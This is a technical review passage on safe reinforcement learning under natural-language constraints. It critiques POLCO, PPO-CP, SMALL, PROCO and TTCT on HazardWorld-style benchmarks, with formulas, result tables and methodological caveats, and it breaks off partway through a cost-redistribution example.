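The policy network gets information from the text only through the two masks and the threshold. This matters most for rules about order.

Suppose two runs use the same map, but the rule is "no water after grass" in one and "no water after lava" in the other. At the start, the correct masks are blank in both runs and the thresholds are equal. One route to the ball crosses grass, the other crosses lava, and the key is across water. Under the first rule, the agent should take the lava route, because after crossing grass it could not reach the key without breaking the rule. Under the second, it should take the grass route for the same reason. But the policy's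 inputs are identical in the two runs, so it must choose each route with the same probability in both. If the rules are equally common, it chooses the wrong route half the time.

The constraint mask covers only the squares in view, so it is also blank after the trigger if the agent has touched grass but no water is nearby. The interpreter's LSTM may retain the memory of touching grass, but the policy can't use it until water appears. If the agent reaches a fork with water just out of sight down one path, it has no reason to prefer the other.

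POLCO can therefore learn to avoid squares that are forbidden now, but it is unlikely to learn to avoid moves that would limit its later choices. The paper's formal policy does take the sentence as an input, so a designer could remove the first problem by passing the sentence vector to the policy network. Also passing the LSTM's memory would address the second.

### Training in two stages

In the first stage, an agent that moves at random collects the data for the interpreter. HazardWorld's own cost function supplies the true mask for each view and the true threshold for each sentence. Training adjusts the mask network to reduce the *cross-entropy*

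$$L_{\text{mask}}=-\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}\Big[y_{ij}\log \hat y_{ij}+(1-y_{ij})\log(1-\hat y_{ij})\Big],$$

averaged over the data. Here y is 1 if a square is forbidden and 0 if it isn't, and ŷ is the predicted probability that it is forbidden. If the network gives a forbidden square a probability of 0.1, that square adds 2.3 to the sum. A permitted square with a probability of 0.9 adds the same amount. Missing a hazard and inventing one are equally bad by this measure, although most people who forbid something would rather have the robot take a needless detour.

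The threshold network minimises the squared error

$$L_{\text{threshold}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(h(x)-\hat h(x))^2\big].$$

This works well when the sentence contains the number. When it doesn't, predicting the average of the thresholds paired with that wording minimises the squared error. If workers with budgets of 1 and 5 had both written "lava hurts, so don't overdo it", the network should predict 3, which is wrong for both. Squared error also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, and it penalises predicting 1 for a total ban no more than predicting 5 for a budget of 4, although the first mistake allows something the rule prohibits. Rounding down helps a little, since it turns 0.9 into 0, but the budget mask keeps the unrounded value. Even a perfect prediction recovers only the number in the worker's prompt, which may differ from the risk a speaker would tolerate.

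Random exploration suits HazardWorld because the grid is crowded. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu, 2026), which adapted the benchmark for language-model agents, reports that the original code gave each interior square a 50 per cent chance of being a hazard. A random agent on such a map soon touches grass and then water. In a house with few hazards, it might never trigger a sequential rule, leaving the interpreter with only blank masks to learn from.

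The agent also breaks rules while exploring at random. This first stage lasts 5,000 runs, or up to a million steps, before the agent tries to comply. Yang and colleagues include these violations in their training curves.

The second stage trains the policy for 2,500 updates of 10,000 steps each, 25 million steps in all, with the projection method described earlier. The costs in this stage come from the predicted mask, not from the true cost function. The projection can therefore limit only the predicted cost, although Yang and colleagues write that training the interpreter first "ensures cost satisfaction". If the LSTM's state no longer records the grass after twenty steps, for example, the mask goes blank and the predicted cost stops rising. The projection then makes no correction, even as the agent walks through water and the true cost goes up. Training the interpreter and the policy together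 was worse, because the policy then adapted to masks and thresholds that were still inaccurate.

Mixing rules in a batch creates another difficulty. The constrained problem requires each sentence's average cost to stay within that sentence's threshold. But a batch has about 50 runs, each with one sentence from a pool of 787, so most sentences don't appear in it. Yang and colleagues' published update has a single cost and a single threshold. If it compares averages over the whole batch, low costs under one rule can offset violations of another. For example, if half the runs allow five steps on lava and use none, and the other half break a ban twice each, the average cost of 1 is below the average threshold of 2.5.

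### Results

Yang and colleagues compared POLCO with three other agents. One moves at random. The other two use a *constraint fusion* network, which turns the sentence and the current view into separate vectors, joins them, and chooses an action without masks or a predicted threshold. One of these two is trained with the projection method, and the other with *trust region policy optimization*, which improves the reward in small steps and ignores the constraint.

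They measured violations by

$$\Delta_C=\max(0,\;J_C-h),$$

the amount by which the average cost exceeds the threshold. Because the average comes first, frugal runs can cancel out excessive ones, so a robot that ruins its lava shoes in half of all runs can still have a Δ_C of 0. With a threshold of 0 this can't happen, and Δ_C is simply the average cost.

In the transfer test, the agents continued to learn with new rewards and sentences, but without a penalty from the true cost function. Yang and colleagues did not retrain the interpreter. In the grid, POLCO had the smallest overruns and the highest rewards for all three kinds of rule. The constraint-fusion agent with the projection method had larger overruns and in most cases failed to improve its reward. With the original rewards and new sentences, POLCO again had the smallest overruns. The constraint-fusion agent also complied with relational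 rules, but it received relatively little reward.

The robot results were less uniform, with POLCO earning more reward with fewer violations in most cases but not all. For budgetary rules with a threshold of 0, the agent that ignored the constraint earned the most reward and had very large overruns. The random agent had a small overrun (Δ_C) because random forces on its controls hardly moved it, so a small overrun is weak evidence of good performance unless the reward is also decent.

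The published paper reports rewards up to 11 times higher than those of existing approaches and violations up to 1.8 times lower, a reduction of at most about 44 per cent. The 2020 version, which had no robot tasks, reported 76 per cent fewer violations on average and returns six to seven times higher. Reward ratios are unreliable here because a weak baseline's reward can be close to zero, and the results have no error bars. Yang and colleagues describe HazardWorld as far from solved, especially for tasks that need planning or memory.

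POLCO was also tested on several rules at once. It trains on one sentence per run, so for this test the masks of the separate sentences were added together and the policy was left unchanged. It earned more reward and committed fewer violations than the baselines. Addition works for a lava budget and a ban on water after grass, because the two rules mark different squares. If two rules forbid the same square, the sum is 2, a value that a perfect mask never had during training. Thresholds are also harder to combine. The design allows the budget mask to hold different entries for a budget of 5 and a ban, but the policy never trained with two thresholds in the same run.

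### What made the difference

It is hard to tell which part of POLCO produced its advantage. Yang and colleagues gave the constraint-fusion network almost the same number of parameters, but the two models differ in several other ways. POLCO learned from true masks and thresholds in its first stage, and the fusion network had no such stage. POLCO also keeps a count of violations and, for sequential rules, a memory of past views. The fusion network's LSTM processes only the words of the rule, and the rest of the network uses only the current view, so it has no record of whether the agent has touched grass.

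Experiments that remove one part at a time could have settled this, but Yang and colleagues ran them only for budgetary rules, and with true masks and thresholds instead of predicted ones. The full system performed best, with 5.12 per cent more reward and 2.22 per cent fewer violations on average. Without the constraint mask, the overrun was 66.67 per cent higher. Because the full system's overrun was close to zero, the difference in actual steps on lava may have been small. The modest gain from the other parts fits Altman's result that a limit on the average doesn't require a record of the remaining budget. Yang and colleagues did not use these experiments to test the LSTM used to keep track of the grass, or to measure how much damage a wrong mask does.

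Cui and colleagues added to these doubts when they adapted HazardWorld and found that the released code never lifted a ban that was supposed to end. Under "do not visit the lava before visiting the water", lava stayed forbidden after the agent had been to the water, so an agent that followed the rule correctly would still incur costs. They advise caution about earlier numerical results for rules of this form. Rules like the one about water after grass don't depend on the faulty lines of code. In the sequential prompt they print, Yang and colleagues ask for "after" rules, so it is difficult to say how much the fault affected their published averages.

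The problem with relational rules was that the code recorded a violation only when the agent stepped onto the hazard itself, so it treated both "stay two squares away from water" and "stay one square away from water" as "don't step on water". If the published experiments used this code, their relational results provide little evidence about whether agents can learn to keep a distance. Cui and colleagues also found that the same random seed didn't reproduce the same scenario, and that on large grids the random placement often put objects out of practical reach or left the best route free of the forbidden terrain. When the best route is already free of that terrain, an agent can comply without understanding the rule.

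### Labels and certainty

With POLCO, the person who instructs the agent doesn't have to write a cost function, but whoever trains it must still program the correct mask for every kind of rule before the interpreter can learn. Dong and colleagues' main objection to earlier methods is that they typically need a manually designed cost function for each constraint. Yang and colleagues accept the point and suggest training without explicit labels as future work. The labels are easy to produce for a grid with three terrains, but for a rule like "don't get too close to the TV", someone would have to decide how close is too close in thousands of example scenes, which is much of the work that stating the rule in words was meant to replace.

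The mask also relies on predictable movement. In HazardWorld's grid, an action always has the same result, so a map of forbidden squares is equivalent to a list of forbidden moves, and an agent next to a permitted square can always avoid a violation. The averages in the constrained problem therefore cover only maps, starting points and the policy's random choices. On a slippery floor, a permitted square beside the water would carry some risk, because an agent trying to avoid every forbidden square could still slide in.

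## Using language models to judge each step

POLCO could learn its masks only because HazardWorld's code supplied the correct one for every view. Language models have already learned from ordinary text that someone who can't swim should keep out of water, so several groups have used them to compute the cost without labelled scenes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, by Lou, Zhang and colleagues, introduced an early system called PPO-CP. Its language models are long outdated, but a system published in 2026 follows the same basic design.

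At every step, PPO-CP compares the instruction with a short description of what the agent is doing. For example, an instruction in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent magic shoes for walking on lava and meadow, then adds, "But you cannot swim." In PPO-CP, GPT-3.5 would first condense this, perhaps to "Do not enter water." A hand-written program would then fill in a template to describe the agent's current situation, such as "Agent is on a water tile."

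A second language model, the *encoder*, turns each of these texts into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. PPO-CP compares the two embeddings u and v by their *cosine similarity*,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the similarity exceeds a detection cutoff, the predicted cost of the step is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The cutoff was 0.4 in the grid and 0.55 in the robot tasks.

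Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the rule has the embedding (4, 3), "on a water tile" has (5, 12) and "on a lava tile" has (−5, 12). The water tile's similarity to the rule is 56/65, or 0.86, and the lava tile's is 16/65, or 0.25. With a cutoff of 0.4, the step on water has a cost of 1 and the step on lava has a cost of 0.

The predicted cost replaces C in the constrained problem, and a Lagrange multiplier keeps its expected sum below the threshold. The designer sets that threshold before training, and the rule's text does not affect it. The policy also receives the rule's embedding, so it can learn to behave differently under different rules.

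Before training the policy, Lou and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on pairs of instructions. For each pair, they minimised

$$\tfrac12\big(Y-\cos(u_1,u_2)\big)^2,$$

where Y is 1 if both instructions forbid the same thing and 0 if they don't. If "avoid water" and "avoid lava" start with a similarity of 0.6, the loss is 0.18, and training pushes their embeddings apart. However, these pairs only compare rules with other rules. They never show the encoder the difference between a scene that breaks a rule and a scene that merely involves the same terrain.

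### How accurate the predicted costs were

The tests used a version of HazardWorld's grid in which each instruction was to avoid one kind of terrain, with no budgets, distances or rules about order. Lou and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of declared violations that were real, and *recall*, the share of real violations that the system declared. The last two columns show these percentages as errors per 1,000 real violations.

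| Encoder | Precision | Recall | Missed violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 87.4% | 86.6% | 134 | 125 |
| After fine-tuning | 89.8% | 98.0% | 20 | 111 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the missed violations but few of the false alarms. Agents trained on the predicted costs were about as safe as those trained on ground-truth costs, and in some tasks safer. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms taught the agent to avoid risky actions that the rule allowed.

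Condensing the instruction also reduced rule violations from 6.8 to 3.2 per run, with a similar reward, in a layout filled with lava except for one winding path. This is probably because the original wording often mentions permitted terrain too. A scene on lava resembles an instruction that mentions lava shoes more than it resembles the condensed "Do not enter water."

Another experiment replaced the encoder with an LSTM, the kind of network that POLCO used. The predicted costs became so inaccurate that training collapsed, but the LSTM version performed very well with ground-truth costs. An LSTM trained from scratch could therefore represent which rule applied for the policy, but it couldn't detect violations.

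Lou and colleagues also tried asking a language model directly whether the scene broke the rule. GPT-3.5 did badly, and GPT-4 did better but still worse than the similarity method. Both models are old, so this ranking is weak evidence about current ones. Speed and expense still matter because the language model has to judge every training step.

### SMALL: similarity and a verdict

Wang and colleagues found that similarity alone gave an insufficient understanding of the rules. Their system, SMALL, therefore adds a yes-or-no verdict from another language model and extends the method to teams of agents. In the version that Wang and colleagues published in 2026, the predicted cost for each agent is

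$$\hat c=v\cdot\max(0,w).$$

Here v is 1 if the model answers that the agent has violated the instruction and 0 otherwise, and w is a score that rises with the similarity between the instruction and the scene. This similarity is meant to show whether the scene is relevant to the instruction.

The verdicts come from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model by 2026 standards. A run with two robots and 1,000 steps needs 2,000 verdicts, which would take a lot of compute with a large model.

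SMALL adds up the predicted costs of all agents before comparing the total with the threshold. A limit of four violations for a team of two therefore allows one agent to commit all four.

To test SMALL, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called LaMaSafe with three environments. In the first, a grid, each agent looks for its own ball among lava, water and grass. In the second, simulated robots drive or walk to changing targets while avoiding blue circles, green cubes and each other. In the third, five learning cars share a motorway with five others under four rules from the UK Highway Code. There, a crash adds 5 to the cost and a broken rule adds 1.

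The table shows the results for two four-legged "Ant" robots in the easiest layout. The baseline, HAPPO, is a method for training teams. It received the instruction's embedding but had no cost to limit, so training did not specifically push the robots to follow the instruction.

| Version | Reward | Ground-truth cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| SMALL with a random embedding for the rule | 13.9 | 34.5 |
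| SMALL without fine-tuning | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| SMALL without the language model | 12.5 | 10.8 |
| SMALL without the scene summary | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| SMALL without the yes-or-no verdict | 5.1 | 4.8 |

SMALL reduced the cost by 74 per cent and the reward by 7 per cent. The results come from only three training runs per method, and SMALL's cost varied considerably, with a reported spread of ±4.2. On the motorway, SMALL also broke the rules much less often, but its rewards were 10 to 15 per cent lower in some cases.

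Wang and colleagues take the result with random embeddings as proof that SMALL's advantage comes from understanding language. But a random embedding with hundreds of numbers is nearly at right angles to the embedding of any scene, so the score w was probably close to zero. That would have made the predicted cost close to zero even when the verdict was right. If so, the experiment removed most of the penalty along with the meaning, and it can't separate the effect of losing one from the effect of losing the other.

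The rows "without the language model" and "without the yes-or-no verdict" have very different results, although they also sound like the same change. The language model in the 2024 version both condensed the instruction and gave the verdict, so the experiment without it may have removed both functions.

That 2024 version also compares SMALL with agents trained on ground-truth costs. In the hardest layout with four Ant robots, SMALL mostly did about as well as those agents or slightly worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that it sometimes did better because it mistook risky but rewarding actions for permitted ones. Lou and colleagues had attributed their own agents' unexpectedly good results to the opposite error.

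The instructions are a limited test. The 2024 version lists 83 instructions for the grid, all of which forbid water and permit lava and grass. The robot instructions all concern the same blue circles, though the reference is sometimes hard to recognise, as in "Do not walk where the sky sleeps." The cost predictor has to interpret such sentences, but the policy can learn to avoid blue circles without using the wording.

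### Why a related scene need not be a violation

A scene can be about the same thing as a rule without breaking it. In each row of this table, both scenes are closely related to the rule, but only one breaks it.

| Rule | Scene that obeys | Scene that violates |
|---|---|---|
| Lava is fine, but water is off-limits | on lava | on water |
| Keep left | in the left lane | in the right lane |
| Keep left unless overtaking | in the right lane, passing a lorry | in the right lane on an empty road |
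| No water after grass | on water, no grass so far | on water, crossed grass earlier |

The rule "Keep left" shows the problem most clearly. A system that treats similarity to a rule as violation might penalise a driver for staying in the left lane, because a description of that scene shares the word "left" with the rule. Condensing the rule to "Do not drive in the right lane" would help, because the text would then describe the violation. But if the original rule included "unless overtaking", dropping that exception would forbid all overtaking.

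Negation causes similar trouble. "Do not enter water" and "You may enter water" have the same subject and nearly the same words, but the first forbids what the second allows. The template texts in LaMaSafe's grid make this worse because they end in "Hazard detected!" whenever an agent stands on lava, water or grass, even if its instruction allows that terrain.

SMALL's results are consistent with this explanation. Without the verdict, the reward fell from 11.6 to 5.1, while the cost fell only from 5.8 to 4.8. The agent became too cautious, presumably because it also avoided many scenes that resembled the rule without breaking it.

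A yes-or-no verdict can handle negation and exceptions if the model interprets both texts correctly. Wang and colleagues give "keep left unless overtaking" as an example of the context-dependent rules for which they designed SMALL. However, SMALL multiplies the verdict by the similarity score. If a car in the right lane violates "keep left" with a score of 0.2, five such violations add the same cost as one with a score of 1. Rewording the instruction could also change the score, and therefore the cost, of the same behaviour. The threshold therefore no longer corresponds to a fixed number of violations, even if every verdict is correct.

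### Why one step is not enough

Neither PPO-CP nor SMALL, as designed, can express "no water after grass," because both define the cost as a function of the present state and action. SMALL's prompt, as printed in the 2024 version, has the language model judge whether the agent has violated the instruction "based on its current texted observation". The template produces "Agent is on a water tile" whether or not the agent has crossed grass. A better language model wouldn't help, because it would receive the same text in both cases.

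The designer could add past events to the description, as in "Agent is on a water tile. Agent has previously walked on grass." This would give the language model the necessary information, but the designer must know in advance which events matter. In a grid with three terrains, one flag per terrain covers the simple rules of this kind, but in a house, a new instruction could refer to almost anything that happened earlier.

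The model could also read a log of everything so far. It would read 300 entries at step 300 and 45,150 over the whole run. Similarity would still be a poor guide, because "grass, then water" and "water, then grass" contain the same words and probably have similar embeddings. Dong and colleagues compare the instruction with whole trajectories instead of judging each step separately.

Whether the past comes as flags or as a log, the policy needs it too.

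### Writing the cost function as code

A language model can instead write a program that computes the cost, so that no model has to judge each step. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that learn from recordings rather than by trial and error. Its system, PROCO, is meant for recordings with few or no violations, such as those from a robot that a supervisor always stopped in time.

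The language model receives the safety rule in English and an explanation of the robot's sensor readings. It writes a Python function that takes one observation and returns 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe. The prompt specifies that the function should be somewhat stricter than the rule and also return 1 for situations close to a violation.

PROCO then tests the function on up to 100 known violations and on safe recorded moments. The function should flag every violation and between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe moments. If it fails either test, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times.

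In one task, the robot must stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards and must not touch any pillars. The language model revised the function twice:

| Attempt | Unsafe distance to a hazard | Unsafe distance to a pillar | Safe moments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| Second | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| Third | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | target: 10–30% |

The first attempt used the exact hazard distance stated in the instruction, but PROCO rejected the function as too lenient. The extra 0.15 metres in the third attempt came from the target range, which the designer chose, not from the instruction. The distance needed to meet this target also depends on the recordings. If the recorded robot rarely went near a hazard or a pillar, the forbidden zones would have to grow until they covered a tenth of its safe moments.

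A stricter function can also correct for missing information. In a task with a speed limit of 2.34, the sensors reported a walking robot's speed only at the end of each step, although the robot could break the limit during the step. A function with a 5 per cent safety margin flagged 98 of the 100 known violations, and one with a 10 per cent margin flagged 99. The language model then raised the margin to 15 per cent, which put the limit at 1.99.

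The margin also helps PROCO find moments that are still safe but already certain to end in a violation. PROCO learns a model of the robot's movements from the recordings, simulates what might happen next, and applies the cost function to the results. It then uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to estimate whether a violation is still avoidable. With a wider forbidden zone, a robot that can no longer avoid a violation reaches the zone sooner, so the simulation can be shorter and accumulate less error.

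Xue and colleagues combined PROCO with FISOR, an existing method for learning from recordings, and tested both FISOR alone and the combination on 17 tasks. FISOR alone met the safety standard in none of them, while the combination met it in 15. The combination's average reward was lower, at 0.14 compared with 0.50 for FISOR alone, on a scale set by the recordings. The formal problem allows no cost, but the tests were less strict. Xue and colleagues divided costs by 10 and counted a result of up to 1 as safe, so a policy could pass with an average cost of 10 per run.

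Checking the code and letting the language model revise its function up to ten times reduced the average scaled cost from 1.45 to 0.60, with a similar reward. The revisions took at most 12 minutes, compared with nearly two hours for training the policy.

Code handles exceptions more directly than similarity does, since "unless overtaking" becomes a condition that a person can read and correct. Code can also use a memory flag to implement a rule about order. PROCO doesn't support this, because its function takes only one observation at a time. To support it, the designer would have to store the flag with every recorded and simulated moment, which amounts to using the augmented state.

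### Scores from images

PPO-CP and SMALL need a program that describes the scene in words. A *vision-language model* can compare a sentence with an image directly. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used an existing model called CLIP to score images from driving simulators against descriptions of good driving and of trouble, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". They wanted to know whether the scores would change early enough for the car to avoid a collision.

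On a simulated racing track, researchers compared the scores of images from 1 to 40 steps before a collision with the scores of images that no collision followed within the same period. They used the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen image from before a collision scores higher than one from the other group. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. All 96 results were between 0.149 and 0.497, so none of the scores tended to be higher before collisions.

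The score for impending trouble should have risen but fell. A fall in the score for good driving could in principle serve as a warning. But after Tetteh and Fleming adjusted for differences between runs, this fall separated the two groups little better than counting the steps since the start of the run. A measure based on the gap between the two scores detected contact while it was happening, with an AUC of about 0.8, although they tested it on the same images they had used to adjust it.

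Their training method couldn't have used an early warning from the trouble score anyway. It still took the true collision cost from the simulator and added the average trouble score to the update of the Lagrange multiplier. Each update covered 20,000 steps, so the average lost the order of events. The addition was also tiny, equivalent to lowering a cost threshold of 25 by about 0.001.

The score for good driving was added separately to the reward as a bonus, and the results were mixed. In another simulator, Tetteh and Fleming counted runs with a cost above 100, four times the threshold. In the setting with the densest traffic and the largest map, the share of such runs fell from 31.6 per cent under ordinary Lagrangian training to 19.4 per cent. It rose from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent in the easiest setting and did not detectably change in the middle one.

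Part of the improvement in dense traffic may have come from cars driving less. With the image scores, 28.6 per cent of runs had no cost but also very little reward, compared with 5.2 per cent without them. On the racing track, no car completed any of the seven stages in 1,000 test runs, and the methods with lower costs were mostly those whose cars travelled shorter distances.

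## Judging whole histories and spreading the cost

A rule such as "After you touch lava, don't step on grass" causes two problems for a learning agent. First, the system that assigns the cost needs a record of the past, which systems that judge one step at a time, such as SMALL, lack. Second, even a correct cost comes late. If the agent touches lava at step 7 and grass at step 16, it incurs the whole cost at step 16, although touching the lava made the grass forbidden.

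*Credit assignment* means working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later result. Many reinforcement learning methods already do some of this with a *cost critic*, a network that forecasts the remaining cost of a run. Tetteh and Fleming note that a cost critic can propagate an observed collision back to earlier states. If three in ten runs that touch lava later break the rule, a perfect critic forecasts a cost of 0.3 right after the agent touches lava. But a critic needs many runs to learn this, and its input must show that the agent has touched lava.

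Dong and colleagues address both problems with TTCT, the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator. They write the cost as C(s, a, y, τ), where y is the sentence and τ is the record of everything the agent has observed and done so far. Because they end each run at the first violation, at step T, and drop the discount, their constraint becomes

$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[C(s_T,a_T,y,\tau_T)\big]\le B_C(y),$$

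which limits the violation probability. The notation lets the threshold B depend on the sentence, but no part of TTCT predicts it, so the designer still has to choose it.

### Matching sentences with trajectories

TTCT learns from pairs of a trajectory and a sentence that the trajectory violates. A *causal transformer*, a neural network that processes each item in a sequence using the earlier ones as context, takes the observations and actions as input. At each step t it produces a list of numbers, H_t, that summarises the trajectory up to that point. The language model BERT turns the sentence into another list, L. TTCT compares H_t and L by cosine similarity, as PPO-CP did with single scenes, and multiplies the result by a learned factor.

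Two losses train this comparison. The *contrastive loss* works on batches of 194 pairs. For each trajectory, TTCT computes the similarity between its final summary H_T and all 194 sentences, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1. Training raises the shares of the sentences that the trajectory violates and lowers the others. TTCT does the same for each sentence across all 194 trajectories. A trajectory can match several sentences. For example, a run that goes through water and then onto lava breaks both "Do not touch lava" and "After stepping on water, do not touch lava".

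This loss can teach the model about order. A run that goes from lava to grass violates the rule against grass after lava but not the rule against lava after grass, even though both rules contain the same nouns. To tell them apart, the encoders must represent which event came first.

The *within-trajectory loss* teaches the model when to react. It compares L with the summary at every step of one run and again converts the similarities into shares, p₁ to p_T. The loss is

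$$L_{WT}=-\frac1T\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log(1-p_t)+\log p_T\Big].$$

In a three-step run over lava, floor and grass, shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give a loss of 0.14. Shares of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, which put the most weight on the lava, give a loss of 0.74. Training therefore lowers the similarity at the steps before the agent breaks the rule.

During policy training, TTCT checks the similarity at every step and records a violation once the similarity reaches the detection cutoff β. To account for the past, the policy also receives H from the previous step and the sentence's L along with the current observation. Dong and colleagues use two copies of the encoders. One stays fixed and computes the cost, while the other continues training with the policy.

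### Adding costs to earlier steps

A second component assigns a smaller cost to the steps before a violation. It first computes a weight e_t between 0 and 1 from the similarity at step t. A small network F then combines the weighted summary with the sentence:

$$\hat c_t=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(F(e_tH_t,\,L)\big).$$

The *sigmoid* function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted cost of the step is 1 if the similarity is at least β, and ĉ_t otherwise.

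To train F, another layer predicts a total Ĉ(y) from the sentence alone, and the loss penalises the squared difference between this total and the sum of the earlier costs:

$$L_{CA}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\hat c_t-\hat C(y)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Both quantities in this loss are predictions, and neither has a target value. The loss would be close to zero if every predicted cost and total were close to zero, so it doesn't determine which steps should have high costs. That information must come largely from the summaries and similarities that the other two losses have shaped.

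The training pairs also contain only trajectories that broke the paired rule, but the policy incurs the extra costs in every run, including the many in which it obeys the rule. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so even a harmless step adds some cost. At 0.01 per step, the total over 199 steps is 1.99, almost twice the cost of a violation.

As a result, the threshold no longer limits the violation probability alone. Suppose that TTCT detects violations perfectly, that the agent violates the rule with probability p, and that the extra costs average m per run. The constraint on the predicted cost is then

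$$p+m\le B.$$

With B = 0.3 and m = 0.2, the agent may break the rule in at most one run in ten, and with B = 0 no policy can comply.

### The lava rule in one run

Dong and colleagues trace the predicted cost through a run under the rule "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!" The agent first walks over grass, and TTCT correctly detects no violation. At steps 7 to 9 the agent is on lava, which the rule permits, but the predicted cost rises because any later step on grass would now break the rule. The agent then walks on ordinary floor, where the cost at steps 13 to 15 is small but gradually increases. When it steps on grass again, the similarity exceeds β and the cost becomes 1.

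Dong and colleagues attribute the increase on the floor to the agent approaching the grass. That is possible, since the model can see nearby squares. But every trajectory in its training pairs ended in a violation, so the model might also have used the time since the agent touched lava as a clue. A run in which the agent touches lava and then walks away from all grass would help distinguish the two explanations.

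In another example, the agent starts with 20 health points, loses 3 on lava and 2 on grass, and regains 1 in water. The model assigned a higher cost to the lava at steps 13 and 14 than to the grass at steps 3 to 5. Some of the difference may come from the health already lost, because the predicted costs also rise as the agent's health runs low. Under a rule against touching lava more than eight times, the highest cost before the violation came at the eighth touch.

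These examples suggest that the transformer learned something like the flags and counters a designer would otherwise build by hand. But they are only three selected runs, and a violation detector that makes frequent mistakes can still look sensible in three runs.

### How well it detects violations

On held-out pairs, TTCT was 98 per cent accurate. It found 98.2 per cent of the violations, and 80.8 per cent of the violations it flagged were real. For every 1,000 real violations, it therefore missed about 18 and raised about 234 false alarms.

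These three figures imply that violations made up only about 8 per cent of the tested pairs, so a detector that never declared a violation would have been right about 92 per cent of the time. The recall and the false alarms are therefore more informative than the accuracy. The test also used complete trajectories, whereas policy training applies the cutoff at every step. Even a low rate of false alarms per step could affect many runs, although the within-trajectory loss counteracts this.

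The sentences make the test easier than it may appear. Dong and colleagues let a random policy explore and wrote a program that described its trajectories with predefined templates. This produced more than 200 rules, including ones that involve counts, distances, sequences and arithmetic with health points. The researchers then split the pairs of trajectories and sentences at random, so the same sentence could occur in both training and test data. High accuracy on such a test is weak evidence of accuracy on rules that a person words in a new way.

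Templates also bring back hand-written rules. TTCT doesn't need a cost function, but the program that produces its training data must detect which rules a trajectory has broken. Dong and colleagues also wrote a checking function for every rule, which ended the run and supplied the ground-truth cost for comparison. Someone who later uses the trained model doesn't need such a function, as long as the model can interpret the sentence they give it.

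### Fewer violations than with the true cost

The experiments used HazardWorld's grid and a robot that drives to a goal among vases and hazards. Dong and colleagues trained policies with three constrained methods. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, CPPO-PID damps that adjustment, and FOCOPS calculates an improved policy that meets the constraint, then fits the network to it. The table shows the violation probability, with the average reward in brackets.

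| Task and method | Ground-truth cost | Predicted cost, no spreading | Predicted cost with spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 (2.71) | 0.56 (2.57) | 0.28 (2.70) |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 0.40 (2.00) | 0.52 (2.00) | 0.28 (2.01) |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 0.58 (1.53) | 0.43 (0.79) | 0.48 (1.52) |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.26 (0.22) | 0.35 (−0.62) | 0.19 (0.23) |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 0.35 (0.35) | 0.29 (−0.08) | 0.11 (0.36) |
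| Robot, FOCOPS | 0.41 (−0.63) | 0.23 (−0.63) | 0.10 (0.02) |

Ordinary PPO, which ignores the rule, broke it in 88 per cent of runs on the grid and 32 per cent on the robot task. Its reward on the grid was 2.55, slightly below PPO-Lagrangian's. An agent that breaks a rule on the grid loses the rest of the run, so obeying can also increase its reward.

On the grid, PPO-Lagrangian had a violation probability of 28 per cent with TTCT, less than half its probability with the true cost, at the same reward. That is still high for a prohibition. Each run draws its rule at random, so the figure is an average over rules, and the agent may have broken some rules much more often than others.

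Dong and colleagues then used TTCT, trained on HazardWorld's grid, to train agents in a different grid, where a wall of lava with a single gap separates the agent from its reward. They did not retrain TTCT, and the agents' violation rate was comparable to that of agents trained with the true cost. Because TTCT's training had already included lava and the same task, the test shows transfer to a new map but not to new hazards or new language.

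### Understanding text or denser feedback?

An imperfect prediction trains a safer agent than the true cost does, probably mainly because earlier steps are given costs too. Averaged over the table's six rows, the violation probability is 0.44 with the true cost, 0.40 with predicted violations alone and 0.24 with the cost spread over earlier steps, so spreading accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement. Spreading lowered the violation probability in every row except FOCOPS on the grid, where the probability rose slightly but the reward nearly doubled.

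So the improvement over the true cost seems to come mainly from denser feedback. Interpreting the text still matters, because the model has to identify which earlier events to penalise under each of more than 200 rules. But to measure the text's contribution, Dong and colleagues would have needed a comparison group of agents whose true cost was spread over earlier steps by a method that doesn't use language.

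Such methods exist. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, train agents from recordings in which a supervisor stops each run at its first violation. An LSTM reads the beginning of a run and predicts its total cost, 1 if it ends in a violation and 0 otherwise. The new cost of a step is the change that it causes in the prediction:

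$$\tilde c_t=\hat C_t-\hat C_{t-1}+\delta_t .$$

Here Ĉ_t is the prediction after step t, and it starts at 0. The correction δ_t is 0 until the last step, where it equals the true total minus the final prediction. Suppose two runs start identically and cross lava, but only one ends on grass:

| Place | Prediction, rule broken | New cost | Prediction, rule obeyed | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
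| Floor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
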